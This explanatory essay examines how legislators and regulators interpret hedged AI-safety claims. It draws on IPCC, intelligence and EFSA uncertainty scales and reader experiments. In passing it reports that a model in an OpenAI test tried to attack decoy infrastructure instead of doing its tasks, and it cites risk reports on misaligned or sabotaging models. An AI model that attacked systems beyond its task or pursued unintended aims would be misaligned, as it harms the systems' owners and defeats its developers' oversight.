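# How policymakers and regulators read hedged technical claims about AI safety

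## What a hedged claim says, and what counts as misreading it

AI safety researchers study how AI systems might cause serious harm and how to prevent it. Many of their claims concern events that have not happened, or that have happened only in tests, such as a model helping someone build a weapon, breaking into a protected network or disobeying its developers. Researchers usually hedge these claims, writing that a model "could" do something, that they "cannot rule out" a danger, or that a behaviour appeared "in a laboratory setting". Legislators, regulators, standards bodies and journalists then have to decide what to do with these claims, which many of them encounter second or third hand.

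A hedge is a word or clause that limits how strongly an author makes a claim, how widely it applies or the conditions under which it holds. Hedges in AI safety writing serve at least five purposes, and a reader who treats them all as a general "maybe" misses much of what the author meant.

### Kinds of hedge

The weakest hedged claim is that something could happen. For example, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a post about a forthcoming model, states that a model with advanced hacking skills "could itself cause cyber harm if misaligned", meaning if it pursued aims its developers did not intend. The word "could" is accurate whether the chance of harm is one in three or one in a million.

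Probability hedges commit the author to more. METR (2026), a non-profit that tests advanced models for dangerous abilities, judged Claude Mythos 5, a model from the AI company Anthropic, "likely unable to fully and reliably automate R&D" on leading-edge projects lasting several weeks. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) put the risk that a model's own misaligned actions would contribute to a later catastrophe at "very low, but not fully negligible". A hedged claim can also rest on other hedged claims. In Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), the claim that severe, pervasive and undetected misalignment is "very unlikely" has four supporting claims, each rated only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Quoting one supporting claim alone makes the company sound more worried than it was.

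Other hedges concern the limits of the evidence. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it "cannot rule out critical cyber capabilities" in Astra. This describes how far testing had got and gives no probability. Teigen's *Dimensions of uncertainty communication* (2022) lists "it cannot be ruled out" among the phrases too indeterminate to be useful.

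A condition restricts where a finding applies without weakening it. OpenAI gave its earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol very hard hacking tasks and planted decoy targets nearby, to see whether it would attack the surrounding infrastructure instead of doing the tasks. The model tried to attack it in 56% of tests. The number is exact, but OpenAI added that it applied to "the test conditions without cyber safeguards, not normal production use".

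Precautionary hedges are the ones readers most easily mistake for assertions. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it switched on a stricter set of protections, called ASL-3, while stating that it had "not yet determined" whether the model needed them. Its policy requires these protections for models that cross a danger threshold and also for models that the company has not yet shown to be far enough below it. An outsider could therefore infer only that Anthropic had not shown the model to be far enough below the threshold, or had chosen to err on the side of caution. Different kinds of hedges often appear together. In a single sentence of its accompanying report, Anthropic wrote that it "could not rule out the need" for the protections and that they were "a precautionary measure".

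### Likelihood, confidence and disagreement

Likelihood is how probable an outcome is, while confidence is how well founded a judgement is, given the amount and quality of the evidence and the agreement among experts. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2019) makes a similar distinction between direct uncertainty, which is about the fact itself, and indirect uncertainty, which is about the quality of the underlying knowledge. In its example of a criminal trial, direct uncertainty is about how probable it is that the accused is guilty, and indirect uncertainty is about how far the court can trust the basis for that judgement, such as a witness's testimony or a forensic expert's competence.

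In a review published in May, METR (2026) agreed with Anthropic's conclusion about a risk from Claude Opus 4.6 but rejected the argument for it. Anthropic had put the risk of a catastrophe from the model automating research and development, in any field, at "very low". Its argument relied on a survey of staff who used the model. METR objected to the sample size and the framing of the questions, and noticed that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion on that evidence alone. Later evidence persuaded it, including its own tests and the absence of any public report of the model automating a key field. A headline that reported only METR's agreement or only its criticism would have been accurate but incomplete.

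Strong evidence of a danger also doesn't mean that the danger is large. The International Agency for Research on Cancer puts processed meat and cigarettes in the same category, "carcinogenic to humans", because the evidence linking each to cancer is about equally strong. Van der Bles and colleagues point out that the category does not indicate how large the effect is and has often confused the public.

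Disagreement among experts is different from uncertainty that they share. Before the raid on Osama bin Laden's compound, by Barack Obama's account, some intelligence officers put the chance that he was there at 30 or 40%, others at 80 or 90%, and the president summed up: "this is basically 50–50". That was good enough for making a decision, but a listener who heard only "50–50" would think the officers were all unsure, when they were fairly sure of different things. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), on how far AI was speeding up the company's own research, shows shared uncertainty. Much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers on both sides were very uncertain how to read it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, shows a partial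 disagreement. METR accepted that catastrophic risk from the models had been low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. A legislator who hears "the experts are uncertain" should want to know whether they share the uncertainty or disagree, because more measurement may resolve shared uncertainty, but when experts disagree it is better to ask each side what would change its mind.

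### The chain of readers

Few officials read the paper or system card (the document a company publishes about a model's tests and safeguards) in which a finding first appears. The finding may pass through a summary, a press release, a news story, a memo by legislative staff and a speech before some of it reaches a statute. Each writer has less space than the one before and a different purpose.

The Astra announcement shows the early steps by which a hedged claim reaches policymakers. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) included "cannot rule out" in its opening sentence. Constantin's *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk* (2026) left the phrase out of its headline but kept it in the summary line, and the word "risk" in the headline arguably conveys some of the same uncertainty. Three days later, Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *OpenAI tightens controls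 on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), a news story on the congressman's website, kept the hedge and discussed the proposed AI Kill Switch Act, which would require companies to keep the ability to shut down their models. The hedge had reached a legislator's office intact, but Lieu's argument for the bill, as quoted in the story, cited break-ins that models had already carried out rather than the hedged claim.

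Warnings about uncertainty can become less clear when one document draws on another. In September 2002 the British government published a dossier on Iraq's weapons that drew on assessments by its Joint Intelligence Committee. As van der Bles and colleagues recount, the official Butler Review later found that the dossier had not made the committee's warnings about the limits of the intelligence clear enough, though it found no deliberate distortion.

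### A four-point test

A reader can check whether a restatement has changed its source by comparing the two on four points: what the author claims, how probable the author says it is, what conditions apply, and what evidence supports it. *Understanding Fine-grained Distortions in Reports of Scientific Findings* (2024) similarly sorts such changes by causality, certainty, generality and sensationalism. In one of its examples, a finding about type 2 diabetes in older people is retold as a finding about everyone with diabetes.

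Amplification means restating a claim as more probable, more general or better established than it was in the source. Discounting means restating it as less probable, narrower or less well established, or treating its hedges as a reason to ignore it.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) is a good test case. OpenAI sorts models by dangerous capability, and "High" in cybersecurity means roughly that a model removes the existing bottlenecks to large-scale hacking. The company treated GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, as High. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, then called it "our first model that hits 'high' for cybersecurity" in a post. The last column of the table gives an invented restatement that errs in the opposite direction.

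| | System card | Altman's post | Invented: "OpenAI found no evidence of dangerous hacking skill" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim | The model may have High capability | The model has it | Nothing suggests that it has it |
| Probability | No figure; "cannot rule out" | No doubt expressed | Implied to be negligible |
| Conditions | Three sets of tests, all easier than a well-defended real network | None given | None given |
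| Evidence | Passes on all three, which is "necessary but not sufficient"; nothing "definitive" | The company's own framework | "No definitive evidence" shrinks to "no evidence" |

Altman's post can be read charitably, with "hits 'high'" just reporting the category the company had assigned, but readers could hardly be expected to see that. Goldman (2026), in *OpenAI's new model leaps ahead in coding capabilities*, quoted the post and explained that OpenAI "believes" the model is good enough to enable real-world harm, which turns a precaution into a belief. The amplification began with Altman, the head of the company that wrote the hedge, and Goldman preserved some of what he had dropped by quoting OpenAI's admission that it lacked "definitive evidence" that the model could fully automate cyberattacks.

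Both terms describe departures from the source, even when the resulting claim is true. Suppose a reporter had written on 8 August that Astra had critical cyber capabilities. That would have been amplification, since OpenAI had said only that it could not rule them out. On 1 September OpenAI announced that it now believed Astra met the threshold, after the model had found and used two previously unknown security flaws during an evaluation. The reporter would have turned out to be right but would still have misreported what OpenAI knew in August. Conversely, a faithful restatement of a mistaken paper passes on all four points.

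The test's weakness is that it compares words, and authors do not always mean their words literally. Teigen describes research on doctors who say a tumour is "possibly" malignant when they think it probably is, and patients often realise this. An official who hears "possible" from a cautious scientist and assumes a higher probability may likewise have understood the scientist correctly. A restatement can also pass the test and still shift the emphasis. "Possible" and "not certain" may express much the same expectation, but they draw attention to opposite outcomes. In August, "OpenAI cannot rule out that Astra is critical" and "OpenAI has not established that Astra is critical" were both accurate, but they would open a speech very differently.

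### What only looks like misreading

A reader can disagree with a source without misreading it. METR, for example, restated Anthropic's argument about Opus 4.6 and then explained why it fell short. A senator who says "the company calls this risk very low, and I think it is higher" has read the claim correctly, even if the senator's reasons for disagreeing are weak.

Selective reading for advantage is harder to distinguish from an honest mistake, because the resulting text can look exactly the same. An advocate may understand a hedge completely and leave it out because it is inconvenient, or quote nothing except the hedge. The Butler Review noted that the British government had wanted a document to draw on "in its advocacy of its policy", while the intelligence committee was trying to offer a dispassionate assessment. The four-point test will detect that a caveat is missing, but not why. The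 reason matters because clearer wording helps a reader who misunderstood the hedge but does very little to stop one who misuses it deliberately.

That leaves the reader who restates the claim correctly and still acts in a way that surprises its author. Here the explanation may be the decision threshold, the probability of harm above which a reader thinks action is worth its cost. On the simplest account, a reader should act if

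probability × harm × share of harm prevented > cost.

In a hypothetical case, a rule would cost $8 million and prevent half of a possible $1 billion harm that researchers have called "unlikely". The rule is worth its cost if the probability of harm is above 1.6% ($8 million ÷ $500 million). One official takes "unlikely" to mean 2%, expects the rule to prevent $10 million in harm (0.02 × $500 million), and supports it, while another takes it to mean 1%, expects $5 million, and opposes it.

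Neither official has misread "unlikely" if the researchers never defined it. Official wording scales define it differently. On the climate panel's scale it covers 0 to 33%, which includes both officials' readings, but on the European Food Safety Authority's scale it starts at 10%, so both readings would be too low.

Those two officials share a threshold but differ over the probability. Officials can also agree on the probability and have different thresholds. If both accept 1% but one thinks the rule would cost only 4, that official's break-even point drops to 0.8%, and he or she would support the rule. If both accept 2% but one expects the rule to prevent a tenth of the harm instead of half, that official sees a benefit of 2 against a cost of 8. The probability would have to exceed 8% for the benefit to outweigh the cost, so this official can believe everything the researchers wrote about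 the danger and still vote no.

The formula leaves out the value of waiting to learn more, and it doesn't account for policymakers who require a certain amount or kind of proof (an evidence threshold) before they will weigh costs. But it does show when a hedge is too vague for the decision at hand. The vagueness doesn't matter if every probability the word allows is on the same side of the break-even point. In this example, the break-even point is 1.6%, and the climate panel's definition of "unlikely" includes probabilities both above and below it, so officials have to supply a more precise probability themselves.

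## Official scales for wording uncertainty: climate, intelligence and food safety

An official who has to guess what probability "unlikely" means has the same problem as American policy planners in March 1951. US intelligence agencies had just concluded that a Soviet-bloc invasion of Yugoslavia that year "should be considered a serious possibility". A few days later, the chairman of the State Department's Policy Planning Staff asked Sherman Kent, who had worked on the estimate, what odds that meant. In *Words of Estimative Probability*, Kent recalls answering about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. This startled the chairman, because he and his colleagues had assumed much lower odds.

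Kent then put the question to his fellow members of the Board of National Estimates, who had all agreed to the wording. One had been thinking of odds of about 20 to 80, another of 80 to 20, and the rest were in between. This troubled Kent more than the planners' misreading, because the phrase had allowed the board to sign a joint judgement without noticing that its members disagreed. He wondered how many of its earlier estimates had the same flaw.

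With a colleague, Max Foster, Kent tried to fix the vocabulary. They began with eleven phrases and attached odds to each, but the distinctions were finer than intelligence data could support. So they started again from the odds and kept five steps:

- "almost certain": 93%, give or take 6 points
- "probable": 75%, give or take 12
- "chances about even": 50%, give or take 10
- "probably not": 30%, give or take 10
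- "almost certainly not": 7%, give or take 5

They reserved "possible" for important events whose odds nobody could estimate, and ruled that it should never take a modifier such as "serious". Used this way, the word is a warning to prepare for something, much like OpenAI's "cannot rule out". Kent cautioned that the warning would fail if writers also used the word for trivial matters.

Colleagues whom Kent called "poets" resisted the scheme, and one of them accused him of giving language a bogus precision. Kent conceded that they had one strong argument, that many readers are poets too and will miss the intended meaning however carefully the author picks the word. He gave up on an agreed vocabulary. In a survey of 240 intelligence analysts and 63 policy officers published by the CIA, respondents broadly agreed on what "likely" and "probable" meant but not on "possible", which suggests that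 the concern about readers was justified for some words.

### The climate panel's two scales

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, has made the most elaborate attempt to fix the meaning of hedges. *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) sets out the rules that IPCC writers follow, which keep confidence and likelihood on separate scales.

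Authors first rate the evidence for a finding as limited, medium or robust, based on its type, amount, quality and consistency. They then rate agreement as low, medium or high. They use the two ratings to choose one of five confidence levels, from "very low" to "very high". There is no formula for choosing the level, and two teams can reach different levels from the same ratings. If evidence is limited and agreement is low, authors report only those ratings and assign no confidence level.

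Authors who can put a number on the uncertainty, from statistics, models or a survey of experts, may also use a likelihood term:

- "virtually certain": 99–100%
- "very likely": 90–100%
- "likely": 66–100%
- "about as likely as not": 33–66%
- "unlikely": 0–33%
- "very unlikely": 0–10%
- "exceptionally unlikely": 0–1%

Mastrandrea and colleagues call the boundaries "fuzzy" and prefer an exact range or a full probability distribution whenever authors have enough information to give one.

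The categories overlap. "Likely" means 66–100%, so an outcome with a 95% chance is both "likely" and "very likely". A reader may reasonably suspect that authors who thought the chance was 95% would have written "very likely", but the definition doesn't require it. "Unlikely" has an upper limit but no lower one, so a reader who assumes it means at least 10% may be overestimating the danger.

Under some of the rules, a missing label has a meaning. Authors should state a likelihood without a confidence level only if they have high or very high confidence in it. If the evidence is overwhelming, they may state a finding as fact, without qualifiers. A reader who doesn't know this could easily assume that nobody had assessed an unlabelled sentence.

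One real IPCC sentence concerns the Atlantic Meridional Overturning Circulation, a system of ocean currents. The authors wrote that it "remains very unlikely" that the circulation will abruptly change or collapse in the twenty-first century "for the scenarios considered (high confidence)". The sentence covers all four points of the test for restatements:

- **Claim:** an abrupt transition or collapse, so a gradual weakening would not count.
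- **Probability:** 0–10%.
- **Conditions:** this century, and only under the scenarios that the authors considered.
- **Evidence:** strong enough, with enough agreement, for high confidence in the judgement.

"High confidence" here applies to the judgement that the chance of collapse is no more than about one in ten. It does not stand for a percentage such as 80 or 90%. The headline "Scientists confident currents will not collapse" would understate the risk, and "10% chance of collapse" would overstate it by treating the top of the range as the estimate.

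Readers would also struggle to work out the bracketed labels from the rest of the sentence. *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration* (Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth, 2025) draws on 8,094 sentences from the IPCC's sixth assessment that end in a confidence label. It cites an earlier experiment in which three college-educated people without climate expertise guessed the hidden labels and got 36% right, compared with the 25% expected from random guessing among the four options. Three people is a tiny sample, but the result suggests that a journalist who cuts "(medium confidence)" to save space removes information that readers cannot recover.

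### How the scales differ

American intelligence agencies returned to Kent's problem after a much more damaging failure. According to the National Intelligence University, the October 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons programmes used confidence language without explaining it. That estimate and the September 11 attacks led Congress in 2004 to require checks on whether analysts "properly caveat and express uncertainties or confidence". The current rules, known as ICD 203, are in *Analytic Standards* (2015), from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI). British analysts have a "probability yardstick", which the UK government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025) sets out. The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) adapted its scale from the IPCC's, and Teigen prints the two side by side.

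| | IPCC | US intelligence | UK intelligence | EFSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Likely" | 66–100% | 55–80% | 55–75% | 66–90% |
| "Unlikely" | 0–33% | 20–45% | 25–35% | 10–33% |
| "Very unlikely" (UK: "highly unlikely") | 0–10% | 5–20% | 10–20% | 5–10% |
| Lowest term | "Exceptionally unlikely", 0–1% | "Almost no chance", 1–5% | "Remote chance", above 0 to 5% | "Almost impossible", 0–1% |
| Neighbouring ranges | Many overlap | Meet | Have gaps between them | Meet |

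American intelligence analysts would call an event with a 42% chance "unlikely", British ones would call it a "realistic possibility", and the IPCC and EFSA would call it "about as likely as not".

The differences can also change a decision. In the earlier example, a rule was worth its cost if the probability of harm exceeded 1.6%. Suppose the experts had called the harm "very unlikely". On the American and EFSA scales, that means a probability of at least 5%, and the nearest British term means about 10% or more, so the official should support the rule. On the IPCC's scale, it means anywhere from 0 to 10%, so the official would still have to guess whether the probability exceeded 1.6%.

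EFSA chose to avoid overlapping ranges in its standard scale. *The principles and methods behind EFSA's Guidance on Uncertainty Analysis* (2018) explains that experts can sometimes put bounds on their probabilities. Its companion, *Guidance on Uncertainty Analysis in Scientific Assessments* (2018), defines a range as the assessors' judgment that the probability would fall inside it if they took more time to specify it precisely. But EFSA's experts don't always use the standard scale. For *Welfare assessment of turkeys (Meleagris gallopavo gallopavo) on farm* (2026), they chose among three overlapping ranges, 50–100%, 66–100% and 90–100%. Readers of EFSA's opinions therefore have to check which scale applies.

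Definitions also change over time. *Science advice and the management of risk in government and business* (Omand, 2010) presented a version of the British yardstick in which "unlikely" meant 15–20% and "realistic possibility" meant 25–50%. A 30% chance, which was a "realistic possibility" in that version, is now "unlikely". Similarly, the IPCC's fourth assessment defined "high confidence" as about an 8 in 10 chance of being correct, but the current IPCC rules forbid reading confidence as a probability.

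Institutions disagree about whether to state probabilities as numbers. The UK government uses words because most intelligence judgements do not come from quantitative data, and a figure such as 55% could look too precise. According to a CIA article, the US Defense Intelligence Agency experimented with percentages in two of its main product lines in January 1976, but the current American standard again relies on words with published ranges. EFSA's experts give numbers more prominence. *BSE risk posed by ruminant collagen and gelatine derived from bones* (2024), on the risk of mad cow disease from gelatine, gives the numerical range first and the matching words after it.

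None of these likelihood tables defines "could" or "might", which AI companies often use. The UK government tells analysts to avoid sentences such as "if X were to occur then Y might happen", because they imply a judgement without stating it. Its *PHIA Common Analytical Standards* say that analysts who use probability wording outside the official scale should explain what it means. The IPCC is less strict in practice, and Teigen notes that its reports repeatedly use "can" and "could", which are not on its official list.

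A published scale is good evidence of what authors meant, or at least of what they had agreed their terms would mean. This makes amplification easier to prove, because a critic can show that a restatement falls outside the stated range. But the scale is poor evidence of what readers understood. The UK government drew on academic research to match its terms to an average reader's understanding, but Teigen finds that institutions rarely test such scales on readers, and that when they do, the tests often show large gaps between the intended meaning and the one readers take. In *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments* (2019), EFSA's advisers Hart, Maxim and colleagues call the question of how to convey uncertainty to non-scientists "under-researched". Most of EFSA's readers also get little help, since only about a tenth of the more than 500 assessments and reports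 it produces each year come with a press release, video or other explanation.

### How consistently authors apply the rules

Even experts who contribute to IPCC reports do not always intend the official meanings of its likelihood terms. *Confidence levels and likelihood terms in IPCC reports* (Kause, Bruine de Bruin and colleagues, 2022) surveyed experts contributing to the sixth assessment cycle, asking what numerical range they would attach to combinations such as "likely" with "high confidence". For "likely", 50% of the answers fell inside the official range when the term was paired with high confidence, but only 18% did with medium confidence. For "very unlikely", the figures were 42% and 20%.

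The test was strict, since an expert who answered 60–80% for "likely" would have failed it even though the official boundary at 66% is fuzzy. The pattern is still informative, because pairing a term with "medium confidence" moved the experts' estimates towards 50%. They were letting doubts about the evidence change their probability estimates, although the guidance treats the two separately. ODNI forbids analysts to put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence, "to avoid confusion", and this result gives the ban some support.

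Interviews with IPCC authors suggest that one source of confusion is disagreement over how the likelihood and confidence scales relate. Kause and colleagues report that some authors treat the two as interchangeable, while others treat confidence as a separate judgment of the quality of a likelihood estimate. When a sentence combines the scales, a policymaker cannot tell which meaning its author intended. Even specialists can misstate the likelihood ranges, as Kause and colleagues do in passing when they give 0–10% for "exceptionally unlikely" and 66–100% for "very likely".

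The scheme seems to suit some disciplines better than others. In the survey, 81% of physical scientists said they always or very frequently followed the guidance on confidence, compared with 53% of social scientists and 50% of engineers, though only 16 physical scientists answered. One respondent asked, "What is the likelihood that mainstream neoclassic economics is right about things?" AI safety researchers might have similar trouble, since many of their claims combine engineering tests with guesses about what attackers, companies and governments will do.

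Authors also choose which findings to include in the summaries for policymakers. Low-confidence findings are fairly common in the chapters of the IPCC's recent special reports but almost absent from the summaries. In interviews, authors explained that space is limited and that governments would ask why the panel was reporting something it had so little confidence in. A summary can therefore report each finding accurately and still make the science look more settled than the chapters do.

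This can hide serious risks. *Uncertainty* (2022), a chapter in Kari De Pryck and Mike Hulme's edited book on the IPCC, gives the example of the polar ice sheets. The fourth assessment left out rapid ice flow, though it noted the omission. An engineer who missed that caveat and built a levee to the published range could have built it too low. In response, the 2010 guidance encouraged authors to describe improbable outcomes with severe consequences.

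### Bargaining over calibrated words

Government delegates also shape the wording, because they approve each IPCC summary for policymakers sentence by sentence before publication. *Uncertainty* uses a bulletin that reported on the negotiations to follow one approval meeting, which the panel held online in July and August 2021.

Saudi Arabia's delegate repeatedly asked for calibrated terms and numbers. The delegate objected to "unequivocally" in the headline statement on human influence, and India's delegate argued that confidence varied between the atmosphere, the ocean and the land. The co-chair replied that the sentence was a statement of fact, and the authors agreed. The compromise kept the claim but replaced "climate system" with the atmosphere, ocean and land. In another exchange, the Saudi delegate argued that "dominant" was not a calibrated word and that "more than 50%" corresponded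 to "likely" rather than "very likely". On the IPCC's scale, however, a probability above 50% is "more likely than not".

Germany's delegate, by contrast, asked why the authors called it "virtually certain", rather than a fact, that land would keep warming more than the ocean surface. The authors answered that natural variability could temporarily mask the warming.

*Uncertainty* interprets the Saudi interventions as a cynical use of the rules to slow the meeting and cast doubt on findings that are hard to quantify. The repetition makes this plausible, but the motive is inferred, and the substance of the findings survived these exchanges. The 2021 meeting may also have been atypical, since authors who worked on the two 2019 special reports recalled that approval meetings rarely dwelt on particular uncertainty terms. The larger effect may come before the meeting, when authors who expect a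 fight keep a contentious finding out of the summary and leave it in the main report, which governments examine less closely. A legislator who reads only the summary won't know that the finding was considered for it.

The IPCC used the 2010 guidance for its fifth assessment and kept it unchanged for the sixth so that the two reports would be consistent. Critics have proposed simplifying it, for instance by dropping the confidence scale and rating scientific understanding on five levels. Kause and colleagues suggest better training for authors and printing the numerical range beside each likelihood term. In September 2025, with the seventh assessment under way, *The role of artificial intelligence in climate change scientific assessments* (Al Khourdajie, 2025) still described the panel's uncertainty guidance note as the authors' guide to assigning confidence. The panel was then planning a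 workshop on assessment methods, which was to focus on whether authors should use AI to help review the literature.

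## Experiments on how ordinary readers take uncertainty words

IPCC reports include a table of likelihood terms, but the table helps only readers who look at it. Psychologists have tested what readers understand by showing people sentences from official reports and asking what probability they thought the authors had in mind.

### Extreme words drift towards the middle

In *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change*, Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009) asked 223 volunteers at the University of Illinois to read 13 sentences adapted from the panel's 2007 report. For each sentence, the volunteers gave their best estimate of the intended probability and the lowest and highest values that seemed consistent with it. Some had no guide to the uncertainty terms, others saw the IPCC's table and could reopen it with a click, and the rest saw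 a numerical range beside each term, either the official range or a narrower one within it.

| Term | IPCC definition in 2007 | Median estimate without numbers in the sentence | Median estimate with numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Very likely" | Over 90% | 86% | 90% |
| "Likely" | Over 66% | 67% | 70% |
| "Unlikely" | Under 33% | 33% | 24% |
| "Very unlikely" | Under 10% | 33% | 17% |

When the terms appeared without numbers, the median reader did not distinguish "unlikely" from "very unlikely". A quarter of the volunteers took "very likely" to mean less than 70%. Misreading terms for low probabilities matters most for catastrophic risks. The rule in the earlier example breaks even at a probability of 1.6%, so an official who took "very unlikely" to mean 33% would value it at about twenty times its cost.

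Readers took "very likely" to mean a lower probability than the panel intended, and "very unlikely" to mean a higher one. Mother Jones' *It Is “Very Likely” That Scientists Are Confusing Us About Global Warming* (2014) concluded that the panel's language sows doubt. That is a fair reading of the first result, but the net effect on public alarm depends on which words a report uses most.

Awkward sentences may explain some of the error, although Budescu and colleagues found no systematic differences between sentences that used the same term, which counts against this explanation. They had rewritten four of the original sentences to balance the terms, and one of the results said that heat waves were very unlikely to "not continue to become more frequent". Anyone who lost track of the negatives would have answered with a high number.

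Budescu and a larger team then ran a similar test in 24 countries and 17 languages, using eight IPCC sentences, and collected almost 11,000 valid responses. In every sample, the public read the terms as closer to 50% than the IPCC intended (Budescu 2016, *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports*). Most people put "very likely" at around 70%, according to Fordham University, where Budescu works. Translation adds to the problem. *Lost in translation?* compared British and Chinese readers and found that the Chinese readings were much further from the IPCC's definitions and varied more.

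The studies agree that readers moderate the most extreme terms, but it is less certain that they do the same with milder words. Juanchich, Teigen and colleagues (2025), in *Negative verbal probabilities undermine communication of climate science*, asked British residents what "unlikely" meant in a climate forecast. The average answer was 19%, and 93% of answers fell within the IPCC's range. Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019), in *Verbal probabilities*, used sentences from American intelligence reports and got averages of 29% for "unlikely" and 73% for "likely". In an earlier survey by Budescu's team, the averages were 44% and 54%, so those readers barely distinguished the two words. The topics and samples differed, and Wintle's participants may have been unusually attentive because they had signed up to hear about a research project.

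### Definitions work when they stand beside the word

In the 24-country study, participants who could click through to the table of meanings did so only about one time in eight. Wintle and colleagues tested whether a more convenient format would help. They gave 924 people, just over half of them Australian, eight statements containing terms from the American intelligence scale. One group saw the words alone. Another could open a table of definitions, a third could hover over a word to see its probability range, and a fourth saw the range in brackets, as in "very unlikely (05–20%)".

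The researchers scored each answer by how far the reader's range overlapped with the official one. Suppose a reader takes "very unlikely" to mean 1–15%, when the scale says 5–20%:

- The two ranges share the stretch from 5 to 15, which is 10 points.
- Together they run from 1 to 20, which is 19 points.
- The overlap is 10 ÷ 19, or 52.6%.

On this measure, a reader who answered 10–12% would score only 13%, even though that answer lies entirely inside the official range, so it also helps to count how many best estimates fell inside the range.

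| Where the definition appeared | Average overlap | Best estimates inside the official range |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 32% | 59% |
| In a linked table | 39% | 64% |
| On hovering over the word | 40% | 65% |
| In brackets beside the word | 66% | 82% |

Only 47% of the people with a linked table opened it, and those who did looked up about two of the eight items. Overall, people looked up roughly one item in eight, almost exactly the rate in the 24-country study. Not opening the table explains only part of the difference, because the overlap was still just 44% among people who opened it at least once.

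When Budescu and colleagues narrowed the range printed beside "very likely", readers' own ranges also shrank, from 23 points to 11. An AI company that has grounds for saying "unlikely (10–15%)" can therefore convey its estimate more precisely by printing those numbers than by relying on a broad official category.

Another option is to change the definitions to suit the readers. *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis* (Ho, Budescu and colleagues, 2017) develops scales from the meanings people already attach to the words. Budescu reports that definitions derived from American answers matched only about 40% of British and Australian readings, though this was better than the 26% matched by the IPCC's definitions.

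Such a scale also has a serious drawback for rare disasters. People use words like "very unlikely" for fairly ordinary chances, so a scale that follows their usage may have no term left for one in a thousand. In medicine, European drug-label rules define a "rare" side effect as one with a probability between 0.01% and 0.1%. *Imprecision and Preferences in Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities in Health* (Andreadis, Chan and colleagues, 2021) pooled several studies and found that lay readers on average took "rare" to mean 10%, at least a hundred times the official figure. In 10 of the 12 samples the review covered, most people preferred numbers, alone or with words, which contradicts the usual excuse for avoiding numbers, that patients don't want them.

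### Severe outcomes change the number

The number a reader attaches to an uncertainty word depends partly on the event it describes. Wintle and colleagues cite research showing that readings shift with the severity of a hazard, for instance between a chance of infection and a chance of death. They also cite a study of weather forecasters who had learned to associate particular numbers with particular phrases. The forecasters' readings still varied just as much when the context changed.

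It is less clear whether an event's severity raises or lowers readers' estimates of its probability. Budescu and colleagues describe work by Patt and Schrag, who found that writers and readers interpret probability words differently and that their interpretations vary with severity. Patt and Schrag suspected that the public would therefore underestimate the IPCC's probabilities. One plausible mechanism is that people choose stronger words for worse events and listeners allow for the exaggeration. If an author sticks to an official scale, listeners who still make that allowance will estimate too low a probability. But fear could easily have the opposite effect by making a vivid disaster seem more probable.

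Severity is also hard to isolate from other features of an event. Disasters tend to be rarer than minor mishaps, and a reader who gives a disaster a lower number may be responding to its rarity. In the Illinois experiment, readers gave "likely" a higher number when it described extreme hot nights and cold days than when it described a four-metre rise in sea level. The researchers thought the vagueness of the first event explained this, but acknowledged that severity might have contributed.

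Whichever direction the effect runs, it creates a practical difficulty for AI safety. A company may use "unlikely" to mean the same range of probabilities for both a billing error and help with a biological weapon, but its readers will probably interpret the word as a different probability in each case.

### Phrases that point towards or away from the danger

Phrases such as "possible" and "not certain" point readers towards opposite outcomes, an effect psychologists call directionality. They test it by asking people to finish a sentence. Most people complete "It is unlikely that the area will be flooded, because" with a reason against a flood, such as the distance to the river. Most complete "There is a small possibility that the area will be flooded, because" with a reason to expect one.

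Juanchich and colleagues ran eight experiments on uncertainty words with 4,150 participants. In one, 481 British residents read climate forecasts containing either "unlikely" or "there is a small possibility". Their average probability estimates were similar, at 24% for "unlikely" and 19% for "a small possibility". But 97% of those who read "unlikely" chose a reason why the event would not happen, compared with 20% of those who read "a small possibility".

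The participants also saw a graph of how many climate models predicted each amount of sea-level rise, and chose a value to complete the forecast. When the forecast used "unlikely", 60% picked a value that no model had produced, compared with 11% when it used "a small possibility". Many readers seem to take "unlikely" to describe outcomes that the evidence does not support at all, even though they give it a probability of about one in five.

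Some experiments have found that directionality affects choices as well. Wintle and colleagues describe a study in which one group read that a medical treatment had "some possibility" of being effective, and another read that its effectiveness was "quite uncertain". Nearly three times as many people endorsed the treatment after reading the first wording, although a control group gave both phrases the same probability. Juanchich and colleagues cite an experiment with a computer game in which players were less likely to evacuate when a landslide was described as "unlikely" than when it was described as having "a small probability".

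Directionality clearly changes what readers think about, but the evidence is mixed on whether it changes how concerned they are. In an experiment with 802 people, the wording of a forecast of 3°C of warming made no significant difference to their concern. A later experiment with 873 people found more concern about temperature rises when the wording was positive.

METR judged, as quoted earlier, that an Anthropic model was "likely unable" to automate research fully and reliably. "There is some chance that it can" could describe the same belief, but would lead readers to think about how the model might succeed. In the 802-person experiment, forecasts that something was "likely" not to happen drew attention away from the event, much as "unlikely" did. By the same logic, OpenAI's "cannot rule out" probably draws attention towards the danger.

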